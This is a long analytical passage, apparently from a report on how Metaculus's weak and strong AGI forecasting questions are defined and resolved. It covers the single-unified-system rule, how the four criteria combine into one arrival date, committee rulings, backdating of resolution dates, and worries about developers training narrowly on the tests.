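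Barnett's clause about actuators is a partial answer, since it lets the system use whatever hardware suits the job, but that hardware has to exist. Picking up a 3 mm screw and feeling when it has gone in far enough requires a good sense of touch. If no robot hand has one, the question stays open until engineers build one that does, however capable the AI is.

To separate the two explanations, a person could try to build the car by operating the robot remotely, using only its cameras and sensors. If the person succeeded, the hardware would be good enough, and any failure by an AI on the same robot would be due to the AI. *FurnitureVLA* did something close to this by collecting its real-world training examples from one person who controlled both arms through a virtual reality headset, so the hardware was adequate for at least that furniture. Nobody seems to have tried this with a model car.

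The two sides also disagree about what the definition is for. Leaving out physical skill would be odd if the definition is meant to describe a machine that can do whatever people can. But the robot test may come too late to mark when AI starts to change the world, because software could transform the economy before any robot builds the Ferrari. Several other definitions of AGI leave out physical work for that reason.

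The car has a large effect on the strong question's date. Current models are probably at or near the pass marks for both exams, so the car is a strong candidate for the last criterion a system will meet. A forecaster who expects AI to match experts at desk work in 2028, but doesn't expect robots to build the car until 2033, should centre her forecast on 2033.

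## The requirement of a single unified system

Aguirre and Barnett both asked for one "unified" system that can do everything on the list. To settle the strong question, a system that built the model Ferrari would also have to pass the two exams and the conversation test. The arrival date is therefore that of the hardest test, or later. Somebody also has to decide where one AI system ends and another begins, which is harder now than in 2020.

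### What "unified" means

The original text of the weak question on Metaculus uses examples to explain "unified". A unified system could explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a pronoun puzzle, or report its progress and name objects while it plays the video game. In Manifold's copy of the strong question, the system could explain an answer from the expert-knowledge exam or report its progress while building the car. Both texts are meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

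The definition combines a rule (the system cannot be a collection of specialists) with a sign that a system meets it (the system can talk about what it is doing). In 2020 this sign was good evidence that a system met the rule. Go-Explore, the program that first mastered Montezuma's Revenge, had no language, so it could not describe what it was doing. Today an engineer could attach a chatbot to Go-Explore, give it the program's log, and get fluent reports about keys and ladders. The pair would match Aguirre's examples but would still be a collection of specialists, which he wanted to exclude.

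A system's explanations don't have to accurately describe how it reached its answers. Both writers say they aren't really asking for "introspection" as an extra ability. A model that remembered an SAT answer from a website and then wrote out a correct derivation would seem to qualify. This rule is lax, because a system that can't tell how it got an answer will have trouble finding its own mistakes. But a stricter rule would have been very hard to apply, because researchers have no agreed way to check whether a model's explanation matches its computation.

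### How four dates combine into one

Suppose the four tests are first passed on the dates T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄, possibly by different systems. No single system can pass all four before the latest of these dates, so the arrival date is no earlier than max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

Requiring a single system can delay the arrival date, because the first system to pass one test may fail another. By March 2023, for example, UNICORN had reached the pass mark on Winogrande and GPT-4 had reached it on SAT mathematics, but UNICORN could not take the SAT and GPT-4 fell just short on Winogrande.

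If a forecaster gives each of the four criteria a 90% chance of being met by the end of 2030, the chance that all four are met by then is between 60% and 90%. It is 90% if the criteria always fail together, and 60% if no two ever do, because the four 10% chances of failure then add up to 40%. If the criteria are independent, the chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

| Chance of each criterion by some date | Bundle, if failures never overlap | Bundle, if the criteria are independent | Bundle, if failures coincide |
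|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 6% | 50% |
| 70% | 0% | 24% | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 95% |

The quoted forecast is a median, the date by which there is an even chance that all the criteria will have been met. If the four criteria were independent and equally likely, each would need an 84% chance of being met by that date. A forecaster who enters 2028 as her median because she thinks each criterion is more likely than not to be met by then has made a mistake, unless she thinks the criteria will be met or missed together.

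The tasks are related to some extent, because the same general progress in AI improves performance on all of them and the tests overlap. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes Turing's remark that questions and answers suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The judge in a Turing test can give the hidden machine a pronoun puzzle or a school mathematics problem, so a system that passes under hard questioning can probably do most of what the weak question's exams require. The video game is less closely related to the Turing test, and the model car is even less so.

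When the criteria have unequal chances of being met, the least likely one matters most. Suppose that by some date a system has a 99% chance of passing each of the weak question's two exams, an 80% chance of meeting the game criterion and a 60% chance of passing the conversation test. If these chances are independent, the chance of meeting all four criteria is 47%. Raising one exam to 100% adds about half a percentage point, whereas raising the conversation test to 80% adds about 16 points. The date therefore depends largely on the binding criterion, the one a system will meet last, and news about the others hardly changes the forecast.

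### Which criterion is binding

Metaculus has separate questions on single tests that resemble some of the criteria, so the forecasts for those tests can be compared with the forecasts for one system that meets all the criteria. The figures below come from copies made between August and November 2025.

| Single-test question | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Difference from the bundle's wording |
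|---|---|---|---|
| Competency on MMLU, the strong question's expert exam | 5 January 2026 | 31 December 2024 to 26 May 2027 | May require more than a 90% average |
| Learning Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes | 28 February 2026 | 27 March 2025 to 27 June 2027 | The weak question allows 100 hours but requires all 24 rooms |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | 10 May 2029 | 9 November 2026 to October 2033 | Neither bundle requires experts as judges and confederates |

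At the end of October 2025, the median forecast for the strong question was June 2033. Forecasters on the long Turing test question gave about a 75% chance that an AI would pass that test by then. If the test is about as hard as the strong question's conversation test, and the two groups of forecasters agreed, then the chance of meeting all the other requirements, given a pass in conversation, was 50/75, or two thirds. Very few people would have doubted that AI could pass the two exams by 2033, so most of the remaining one-third chance of failure must come from assembling the model car or from the rule that one system does everything.

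For the weak question the comparison is less clear. Its median in October 2025 was October 2027. Forecasters on the 30-minute version of the game expected success much sooner, although their median had moved from February to April 2026 in the three months to November, as tends to happen when time passes without a success. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued in 2023 that conversation was the hardest of the four. But Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed by December 2024 with 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%.

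The crowd therefore seems to have expected both the game and a silver-type conversation test to be passed before the date it gave for the full set of tests. These forecasts can be consistent, because passing every test by a given date can be less likely than passing any one of them. For example, if the exams are certain to be passed by October 2027, and the game and the conversation test are independent with a 71% chance each, the chance of passing all of them by then is about 50%.

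Some of the forecasts don't fit together. Metaculus displays *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) beside a related question on how many years will pass between the silver Turing test and an AGI system, which had a median answer of 1.3 years. The weak question requires a silver-type test, so its October 2027 median implies at least an even chance that an AI would have passed one by then. Adding 1.3 years gives early 2029, more than four years before the strong question's median at the time. Medians don't add exactly, though, and the interval question may define AGI differently. The interval question also had only 41 forecasters, which is probably reason enough not to rely on it.

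### Ethan Mollick's list

The unified rule has mattered most in public argument over a list that Mollick posted on X. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that on 14 February 2026 he counted three of the weak question's four tests as met, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Loebner-type conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. He returned to the list on 10 March, and *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated, quotes his joke that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now". He presumably meant that an AI company could teach a model the game and claim the milestone.

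Mollick credited three different models, but the rule requires a single system. The abilities of each model show how far his list is from meeting that requirement.

| Model | Conversation | Winograd schemas | SAT mathematics | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | No known pass | Almost certainly below 90% | Could not read images | No known attempt |
| GPT-4 (2023) | No pass in the three-party test | 87.5% | 700, above the required 600 | No known pass |
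| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Fooled 73% of non-expert judges in five-minute games | Likely pass, no published score | Very likely pass, no published score | No known pass |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | No published three-party test | Almost certain pass | Almost certain pass | Third level, rooms not counted |

GPT-4.5 alone would have been a better example than the trio. It was newer and generally stronger than GPT-4, so it could probably have passed both exams, and it had the best conversation result. But its judges were not as well informed as the criterion seems to require, so counting three of the four criteria as met would still have been generous.

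A single model released in 2026 is more likely to meet everything on his list. Astra can certainly read a page of SAT questions and talk about what it is doing while it plays a game, so it would easily handle the examples in the definition of "unified". But there has been no conversation test with informed judges, and no run of the game that clearly meets Aguirre's conditions.

A company's newest model may also do worse than its predecessor on an old test. GPT-5 may be an example, since it scored lower than GPT-4.5 in conversation, though GPT-5's games were longer. Companies train their models to be useful assistants, and each release is a new system that has to pass every test again.

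Mollick's March post drew on one by Stefan Schubert, a philosopher and psychology researcher. According to Blockchain.News's summary of the exchange, forecasters now expect weak AGI later than they did before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That can't be true of the whole period before the launch, since the median was 2036 in April 2022, but it may well be true of the months just before it. The Metaculus median has also moved later since a trader opened Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025. It was 18 October 2025 when the market opened and September 2027 by October 2026.

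The date moved back by nearly two years while the models improved so much, which can be reasonable when a question bundles several requirements. The models improved most on tests that had stopped being the obstacle. Meanwhile, forecasters saw that nobody was running the game or a proper conversation test, and they had more time to read the detailed criteria. One trader on the Manifold market, who correctly bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025, gave only two reasons, the game and the unified system rule.

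### Training one network on the four tests

The unified rule should stop a developer from combining four specialists. Critics of the questions argue that it fails to stop a subtler trick. Their objection goes like this:

1. The rule excludes specialised parts. It does not restrict what the developer trains the system to do.
2. One neural network can learn several unrelated tasks with a single set of weights, so it has no separate parts to object to.
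3. A developer could therefore train one network on the four tests alone, teach it to comment on its answers, and meet every condition.
4. Such a network might be hopeless at everything else.
5. So a system could settle the question without being generally intelligent.

The best historical support for the claim about networks is Gato, a single network that DeepMind announced in May 2022. It had about 1.2 billion weights, which was small for the time. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and with the same weights it played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of the tasks. It learned mainly by imitating recordings of specialist programs, and its conversation was often shallow or wrong.

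Gato was a single system rather than a set of sub-systems, since it used the same weights for every task, but it was far from general. DeepMind kept four tasks out of the training data to test how quickly Gato could learn them, and its earlier training gave little or no help on one of them, the Atari game Boxing. This is good evidence that one network can do many things without being able to learn a new one easily.

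Gato also shows why Aguirre's examples matter. It could play a game and chat, but DeepMind does not seem to have shown it chatting about the game it was playing. A judge who asked Gato to name the objects on the screen and report its progress would probably have found that its skills were largely unconnected. A developer could train it to give such commentary, but that would be one more skill to teach.

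The objection is weakest in assuming that a developer can train narrowly for all four tests. That works for the pronoun puzzles and the SAT, which have known formats and many published examples. But an informed judge in a conversation test can ask about anything. To prepare a network for that, a developer would have to teach it most of what an ordinary adult knows, and the result would no longer be narrow. One critic imagined somebody giving GPT-5 extra training on SAT mathematics, Winogrande and Montezuma's Revenge, but this example leaves out the conversation test and starts from a model that already has a very wide range of abilities.

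The limit on practice also protects the game requirement. If the extra training used less than 100 hours of play, the network would have learned the game as quickly as Aguirre asked. If it instead imitated recordings of a specialist program, as Gato did, a fair judge would count the specialist's hours too. The SAT requirement no longer has the equivalent protection of a ten-exam limit.

Defenders of the questions say that any single system that passes four such different tests would also be able to pass many others, and would therefore be general. This is a reasonable inference for a system with broad training, but not for one trained on the tests themselves, because passing them would then be much weaker evidence of other abilities.

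One defender replied to the fine-tuning example by conceding the point about the wording but noting that nobody had done it, although it already seemed possible. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on companies' motives, which could change quickly. Mollick joked about this kind of stunt, and the publicity from being "first to AGI" could be worth far more than the cost of a conversation test and some Atari games. This possibility is a reason for forecasters to choose a slightly earlier date.

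The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets people bet on this worry. Its creator suspected that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities on its own, might still satisfy the strong question, and promised to judge by personal feeling whether the system that satisfied it deserved to be called AGI. Seven traders with very small stakes put the probability that the question is too weak at 76%, so the figure is closer to an informal poll than a forecast.

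The definition ends by requiring "a single system applicable to many problems". A judge could arguably use this clause to reject a network that could do only the four tests. To do so, the judge would have to try the system on something outside the list, and neither question provides for that.

### Where one system ends and another begins

When Aguirre and Barnett were writing, an AI system was usually one trained network. In 2026 it is usually a model surrounded by software that supplies prompts, memory and tools, and sometimes by other models. Some of these additions don't make the system less unified. For example, the persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's score in conversation is only an instruction, and a person doesn't become a different person by reading instructions.

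Memory is a bigger addition. The notes of Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, describe GPT-4 as "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because of its wide-ranging test results. A harness that keeps notes makes up for part of the amnesia, and the effect can be large. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same weights. With a pass mark of 90%, it would have failed with the first harness and passed with the second.

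The name "GPT-6 Astra" therefore doesn't fully identify a system, and a claim that a model has met a criterion is incomplete without a description of the harness. Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses was a specialised game-playing program, so neither would break the unified rule. A company would undermine the rule if it used one harness for the exam, another for the game and a third for conversation, each adjusted for its test. The weights would be the same, but much of the skill could come from the adjustments. The natural safeguard is to fix one configuration before testing starts and use it for all four tests.

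Some forecasters already distinguish a generic harness from a specialised one. *hurtling through 2026*, a post that checks one person's AI predictions for the year, includes the guess that models could meet a strict standard for making a game from a one-paragraph prompt if they had "a good generic agent harness". A generic harness would presumably also help with other tasks, unlike one that contains a map of Montezuma's pyramid.

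Tools make it harder to judge whether a system is unified. A calculator seems fine, since people may use one on part of the SAT. If a language model starts Go-Explore and waits for the result, the combination is cobbled together, however well the model describes the rooms, because Go-Explore explored them. It is harder to classify a model that writes its own learning program, trains it on 90 hours of play and lets it finish the game. The program is a specialist, but a general system wrote it from scratch, stayed within the practice limit and could have written many others. There is a good argument that this shows more generality than playing the game directly would, but a judge who read the rule literally could still refuse it.

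In August 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5 as a "unified system" made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Despite having several parts, GPT-5 would probably meet Aguirre's requirement for a single unified system, because both models handle the same broad range of tasks and neither specializes in one of his tests.

The robot is the difficult part of the strong question. In Anthropic's experiments, language models did best at robotics when they supervised a separate network trained to move the arm. The first machine to build the Ferrari is likely to work in a similar way, with a general model reading the manual and checking the photographs while another network turns its instructions into movements. A strict judge would call the second network a specialised sub-system, while a lenient one would compare it to the actuators that Barnett allowed, although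 he asked for a unified "software system" and the network is software. Under the strict view, a robot could finish the car some years before the question resolves.

A group of cooperating agents is easier to judge if they are all copies of one model. The copies may take different roles, with one watching the screen and another planning the route, but each could do the other's job. They would need to share enough information for whichever copy is talking to the judge to answer questions about what the others did. They would also have to share the practice limit of less than 100 hours. Ten copies that play for ten hours each have used 100 hours, which already breaks the limit, and ten copies that play for 99 hours each have used 990.

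If the agents are different models and one takes part only in the game, a judge could remove that model and run the tests again. If the group then fails the game but passes everything else, the removed model was a specialist.

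## How the questions would be resolved, and by whom

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, including when it is unclear whether a paused game counts as real-time play or whether a group of agents counts as one system. Metaculus compares a question's text to a legal contract, and its administrators try to follow a reasonable reading of it. Aguirre and Barnett each also wrote instructions for settling their own questions. The two sets of instructions look similar but could lead to different answers in a disputed case.

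### Three routes to an answer

A direct demonstration that one system meets all four criteria can settle either question. A system can also qualify without taking the tests if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it can pass them. Alternatively, a committee can decide by majority vote. Its members are the question's author and two AI experts he chooses "in good faith".

The committee has different powers in the two questions. In the original text on Metaculus, the weak question's committee votes on whether a system qualifies only "in case of contention". In Manifold's copy of the strong question, the committee is one of three routes to resolution, and the question resolves by "whichever comes first".

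| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct demonstration | Settles the question | Settles the question |
| Developers' statement | Settles the question if nobody disputes it | Settles the question if it is credible |
| Vote by the author and two experts | Settles disputes | Can settle the question without a demonstration or a statement |

Suppose a company announces that its new robot meets all of Barnett's criteria, but most researchers doubt it. Under the weak question's rules, the committee would vote, and a majority against the company would keep the question open. Under the strong question's rules, a credible statement alone is enough to resolve the question, so a vote against the company would have no effect. To keep the question open, the administrators would have to decide that the statement wasn't credible.

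The strong question's committee could also act even if no company had made a claim and nobody had run the tests. The weak question's committee can act only if there is a dispute, but Aguirre didn't specify who has to be involved. An argument among forecasters over a list like Mollick's might be enough.

A vote protects against one eccentric judgement as long as the members think independently. If each of them had a 20% chance of approving a system that doesn't qualify, at least two of the three would approve it with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. But the author picks the other two, and he may well pick people who read the criteria as he does. If they always agreed with him, the chance of a wrong approval would be 20%.

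### Which date counts

The answer to either question is the first date on which the system "and its capabilities" appeared in a talk, press release, paper or other public report, even if the ruling comes later.

For example, suppose a company publishes a paper on a new model in March 2028. In September, independent testers show that the model passes all four of the weak question's tests. Some forecasters object that the judges in the conversation test were not well informed, but in December the committee rules that the model qualifies. The question then resolves as March 2028, even if nobody knew in March that the model could pass the tests.

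The case for September rests on the words "and its capabilities". If the March paper covered only the model's programming skills, the committee could decide that nobody had publicly described the relevant abilities until the testers did. Neither question specifies how much of the list the first description has to cover. September would also be right if the developers had retrained the model over the summer, since the version that passed would arguably be a new system.

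The order in which the routes produce a result affects the date only if they pick out different systems. For example, a company might claim success in 2030 for its newest robot, while a committee meeting a year later would have chosen a rival's robot from 2029. Under the strong question's rules, the company's claim would come first, and the answer would be 2030.

How forecasts made between March and December 2028 are scored depends on when Metaculus treats the question as closed. A forecast counts in proportion to how long it stands, so in the site's example of a five-day question, each day contributes a fifth of the total. The weak question would have been open for about 107 months by December 2028, so the nine months after the paper would make up roughly 8% of a forecaster's score.

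A draft policy that Metaculus published for feedback would resolve a question like this one just before the event, so forecasts made after March would neither earn nor lose points. The site's FAQ is looser and lets administrators move the closing time back to a point before which the answer was uncertain. In this example the answer was uncertain until at least September. If the question closed then, a forecaster who guessed in June that the March model already qualified would earn points for it. Closing in December would be the worst choice, because anyone who had read the testers' report could put nearly all her probability on March and earn points without predicting anything.

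The choice affects what people should forecast now. If Metaculus ignores every forecast made after the first public description, a forecast made today counts only if no qualifying system has appeared yet, so any probability on past dates is wasted. In October 2026 about a quarter of the weak question's probability was on dates before late September. A forecaster with that curve could spread that quarter proportionally over later dates, multiplying her probability for each by 4/3. Her score would improve by ln(4/3), or about 0.29, whenever the forecast counted.

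Her median would also move from September 2027 to some point between then and November 2029, even though her beliefs about AI had not changed. Either most forecasters expect the question to close later than the draft policy suggests, or they haven't thought about it.

### How Metaculus has settled similar questions

Metaculus has not yet had to use either procedure, but it has resolved a few related questions. The closest in subject was about when the Loebner Prize would award a silver medal. It opened on 24 September 2021 and was due to stay open until 2025, but Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" after 33 days. The contest had already ended, so nobody could win the medal. Only five people had forecast, with a median of July 2031.

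Metaculus now has two ways of closing a question without scoring it. It marks a question "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and "Annulled", an option it introduced in April 2023, when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. The facts about the Loebner Prize were clear, so Metaculus would probably annul the same question today.

The weak question is less vulnerable to this problem because it allows similar tests held elsewhere. Metaculus's policy is also to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent, unless a question rules that out. Administrators would therefore probably look for a similar test before they considered annulling the question.

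The question on whether an AI would pass the "silver" Turing test by 2026 would be a more useful precedent, because a yes would show what kind of conversation test the administrators accept. As of December 2024, Metaculus had closed the question to forecasts but not resolved it. The site used to advise closing questions half to two thirds of the way to their resolution date, so the early closing is not evidence of a dispute. It isn't clear how Metaculus settled the question after the deadline passed.

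Another precedent involves MMLU, the exam in the strong question. *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance* (Lawrence, 2023) asked about scores on that exam when a model is first shown a few worked examples. The median of the 64 forecasts was 26 May 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question on 7 September 2025. The question page doesn't include a reason. Chinese companies had almost certainly built models better than GPT-4 by then, so the problem was probably measurement. Companies test their models with different numbers of examples and different instructions, so two published scores may not be comparable.

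The administrators also annulled Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans*, a question about making forecasts on the site, when it had 185 forecasters and a median of August 2032. They again gave no reason on the page. The wording may have been the problem there too, because "better than humans" doesn't specify which humans or which questions.

These cases are too few to give a rate, and most Metaculus questions have nothing to do with AI milestones. But the cases make it plausible that Metaculus will annul one of the AGI questions, leaving it without an answer. The published median doesn't account for this possibility, and forecasters have no reason to, since annulled questions don't affect their scores.

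*Types of specification problems in forecasting* notes that platforms either void an ambiguous question or let an arbiter decide it. Voiding wastes the work that went into the forecasts. An arbiter provides an answer, but forecasters then have to predict the arbiter's decision as well as the event. Ambiguity is a bigger problem for longer forecasts, because the world has more time to change in ways the question's writer didn't expect. Aguirre and Barnett chose arbiters, which was probably the better option for questions that might stay open for decades.

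### The missing test organiser

A direct demonstration requires somebody to run four unrelated tests on one system. For the weak question, the organiser has to recruit informed judges, photograph an SAT paper and count the rooms a player visits in a video game. No organisation has promised to do this. Instead, enthusiasts such as Krug have tried one test, and forecasters have argued about whether it counted.

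Kurzweil and Kapor avoided this problem in their bet on a Turing test by 2029. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* explains that the Long Now Foundation, the nonprofit organisation behind Long Bets, will arrange the test and declare the winner. Three judges will conduct 24 hours of interviews in all. No other test counts, so the two men don't have to decide whether somebody else's experiment was similar enough. The disadvantage is that the result depends on how well the foundation runs the test.

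The developers' statement partly makes up for the lack of an organiser, because a company can say that its system would pass without running the tests. But the statement has to cover the criteria. In March 2023, a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replied that people were forecasting the question's specific criteria.

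Some criteria are much easier to verify than others. Anyone with access to a model can check its score on MMLU, but if a company said that its robot could build the Ferrari without ever having tried it, there would be no result to check. Barnett's wording seems to allow such a claim, since the system only has to be "able" to satisfy the criteria, and the administrators would have to decide whether it was credible.

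Companies have reasons to exaggerate. A trader on Manifold objected to relying on industry experts, comparing it to asking a car salesman how good the car is. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, such as avoiding regulators' attention or the embarrassment of an outsider showing that the system fails one of the tests. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns question writers about depending on somebody's words in this way. People under pressure tend to choose vague or softened wording, which often leads to a bitter debate about whether they said what the question required.

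The most likely obstacle is that companies have little reason to report results on Montezuma's Revenge, because their customers don't care about the game. A company could announce that it had built AGI without mentioning the game, and the announcement would not meet the weak question's requirements, however widely it was reported.

### The committee and the administrators

If companies say nothing specific and nobody runs the tests, the committee decides. Metaculus probably wouldn't accept this arrangement in a new question. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers not to give question authors any authority over resolution. They also rule out any question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. Listening to one two-hour conversation test would take eight times as long.

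But Metaculus makes an exception for the questions it considers most important, roughly the top 1% by potential impact. It can assign such a question to a Resolution Council, an individual or group with the authority to decide it. The two AGI questions are surely among the site's most important, and a committee of three would qualify as a Resolution Council.

If a council member isn't available, Metaculus may choose a replacement. This is useful because the strong question could stay open for decades, and its author might lose interest, change jobs or die in that time. The rule doesn't specify whether a replacement for the author would choose new experts.

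On Manifold, a user called RemNi created a series of markets on whether AGI would arrive before various other events, and then deleted his account. In *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a moderator collecting views on how to settle the markets disclosed that he had bet heavily against AGI in the next few years. He had to choose between a definition based on a demanding Turing test and one based on an AI that can do a remote worker's job. He expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy, which would help his bets, so he leaned towards the Turing test to avoid accusations of bias.

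His disclosure was honest, but a moderator who picks a definition to avoid looking biased is still letting his bets influence the choice. When a market is ambiguous and its creator is inactive, Manifold requires three moderators to agree on an interpretation, and otherwise cancels the market. This is stricter than the two votes out of three that can settle the Metaculus questions.

Neither Aguirre nor Barnett barred committee members from forecasting on the question they would judge. Forecasters on either question risk their reputations but no money. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which tries to make powerful technologies such as AI safer. That role doesn't give him an obvious reason to prefer an early or a late date, but people who disagreed with a ruling would probably bring it up.

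A committee would have little precedent to work from, because the only known ruling on what any of the eight criteria mean is the administrators' view that the conversation test needs reasonably well-informed judges. Questions about pauses in the game, notebooks and a robot's second neural network are still open. Even a committee's ruling might not be final, because Metaculus can resolve a question again if it later finds that the first resolution was a mistake.

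AI systems may eventually help resolve these questions. Metaculus has a question on when AI will be resolving questions on the site. The answer for 2025 was no, and forecasters gave a 70% chance for 2030.

### Changes to an open question

Metaculus highly discourages changes to a question after it opens, because they can affect existing forecasts. When a change is necessary, the site usually notes it on the page and in the comments. Its administrators consider fairness first. They are most willing to edit a question that is new or contradictory, or to add detail that doesn't alter the meaning much.

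Removing the SAT training limit and the 75% floor fits these principles badly, because both questions had been open for years and both changes made a criterion easier to meet. Metaculus could argue that the old clauses were impossible to apply fairly, but a forecaster who had relied on them could reply that the site's policy is often to annul a question with such a clause.

By February 2026 Metaculus had also moved the end of the strong question's date range to the start of 2080, from 2199 in 2025. Forecasters could previously give different probabilities to 2090 and 2190, but both dates now fall outside the range, so Metaculus would score them alike.

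The reason is probably convenience. The old range covered 180 years and the new one covers 60, so each year takes up three times as much space on the slider, and forecasters can set their probabilities for the next decade more precisely. The change barely affects the median, which is in the early 2030s.

The nearer end date also affects resolution. Nobody can demonstrate that a qualifying system doesn't exist, so the question can resolve as "not yet" only when its range ends. That will now happen about 120 years earlier, so people alive today could see the strong question resolve even if AGI never arrives.

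### Forecasts that depend on the ruling

Several other questions start from the arrival of AGI. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how long it would take to get the first superintelligent AI. In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Barnett asked the same about a superintelligent "oracle", which usually means an AI that only answers questions. The median forecasts have not moved together.

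| Date of the forecast | Months from weak AGI to superintelligent AI | Months from weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 19.7 |
| October 2025 | 32.6 | 22.4 |

Forecasters disagreed a great deal, which these medians don't show. In November 2024, the middle half of the forecast for the oracle ran from about 4.5 months to almost ten years, and the probability of a wait of more than 30 years was 16%.

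If these questions take their starting date from the weak question, backdating affects their answers. In the example above, the count would start in March 2028, nine months before the committee's ruling. A superintelligent AI that appeared in July 2030 would have taken 28 months by Metaculus's count, but only 19 months from when the public learned from the ruling that weak AGI had arrived. If nobody tested the model for three years, superintelligence could arrive before the ruling on weak AGI, and forecasters wouldn't know the starting date until afterwards.

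Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) asks how long AGI will take to arrive after that test. To resolve it, the administrators have to decide which test was good enough to count as silver, and then which system was the first AGI. If they annul either of the questions it relies on, they will probably have to annul this one too. Metaculus now advises question writers not to link questions in this way, because any simplified or misunderstood condition carries over into the next question.

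A small shift in the date could change which forecast applies. Another group of Metaculus forecasts gives the existential risk from AGI according to when it arrives. In October 2025, the figure was 40% for an arrival between 2025 and 2029 and 29% for an arrival in the 2030s. If that group uses the strong question's date, the 40% figure would apply to a system that a company first described in December 2029, although a ruling might not come until 2031.

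Markets on Manifold also depend on the questions, and one may already have different criteria from the original. Manifold's copy of the strong question is supposed to resolve "according to the same criteria" as the Metaculus version, but it still contains the 75% floor, which Metaculus has dropped. A system that averaged 92% on MMLU but scored 60% in virology could meet the exam criterion on Metaculus and fail the one on Manifold. The market's creator would have to choose between the criteria traders had read and the result on Metaculus.

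The Manifold market on whether the strong question is too weak can't resolve until Metaculus settles the strong question. The market's creator must then judge for himself, and he suggests asking whether the system has a fundamental limitation that would stop it from, say, running a company or developing new medicines. If he is unsure, he may poll a couple of AI safety researchers he likes and use their average.

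The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 took its definition from Metaculus but did not use the Metaculus resolution procedure. Its creator said that he would resolve it according to his own view and that of a majority of industry experts. He had bet on "no" because, although he expected weak AGI to exist by the deadline, he doubted that the experts would recognise it.

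## Whether the criteria measure general intelligence or its effects

After the administrators settle one of the questions, people could still disagree about whether anything important had happened. The system that passed the tests might be narrow, or it might be broad but have changed very little. AI might also have transformed the economy years before robots could pass the model-car test.

Critics tend to conflate these complaints, although they have opposite consequences. The Metaculus dates are too early as forecasts of AGI if a narrow or ineffectual system can pass, and too late if AI can transform the world without passing. In 2024, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called both Metaculus questions "just bad questions" and argued for both complaints.

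### The first system to pass may be a narrow one

In *AI Risk timelines* (2026), Greg Colbourn, who wants a global pause on AGI development, took an aggregate of forecasts to imply a 10% chance of AGI during 2026. He argued that governments should treat that year, rather than the median, as their deadline for a treaty. A commenter called fergusq replied that the forecasts relied mostly on poor indicators of AGI, and that neither Metaculus question implied "any sort of generality". The argument runs as follows:

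1. A question resolves on the first system that passes its tests, whatever else the system can do.
2. A system could pass the tests without being general, for instance because somebody trained it on them.
3. Training a model on a few known tasks is much easier than creating general intelligence.
4. The first system to pass is therefore likely to be a narrow one.

The conclusion is less certain than it seems, because the easiest system to build need not be the first one built. Companies spend billions on broad assistants, which people pay for, and nobody sells a network that only takes the SAT and plays Montezuma's Revenge. If a broad model meets the criteria as a by-product of this work, the first system to pass will be broad. The criterion least likely to be met this way is one that companies otherwise ignore, such as the video game. fergusq expected that a company might train for the indicators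 to win publicity for its supposed AGI. The first system to pass might then be a broad model trained specifically on the game, and its success there would be little evidence of how fast it learns.

Colbourn replied that a system able to pass four such varied tests would have to be general. Suppose, for illustration, that a general system has an 80% chance of passing any one test and a narrow system has a 30% chance. If the two are equally likely at first and the tests are independent, four passes raise the probability that the system is general from 50% to 98%. If the tests overlap so much that they count as only two independent tests, the probability rises to 88%. If the developer trained a narrow system on the tests, it would pass almost as often as a general one, so the probability should stay close to 50%. Neither question requires developers to disclose whether they trained for the tests.

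This defence relies heavily on the Montezuma's Revenge criterion. In a comment on Linch's forum post *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (2020), jacobpfau wrote that without this criterion the weak question "would be far from AGI", presumably because no other criterion tests how quickly a system learns.

### Passing without large effects

The definition of transformative AI depends entirely on its effect on the world, whereas the Metaculus criteria don't mention effects. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, held a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AMA* (2021). A reader called MaxRa asked about the difference between her median date for transformative AI, 2055, and the Metaculus crowd's median for "fully general AI", 2035. Linch answered on 29 January 2021 that the Metaculus definition was "considerably weaker" and pasted in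 the weak question's four tests. MaxRa admitted not having read them carefully enough.

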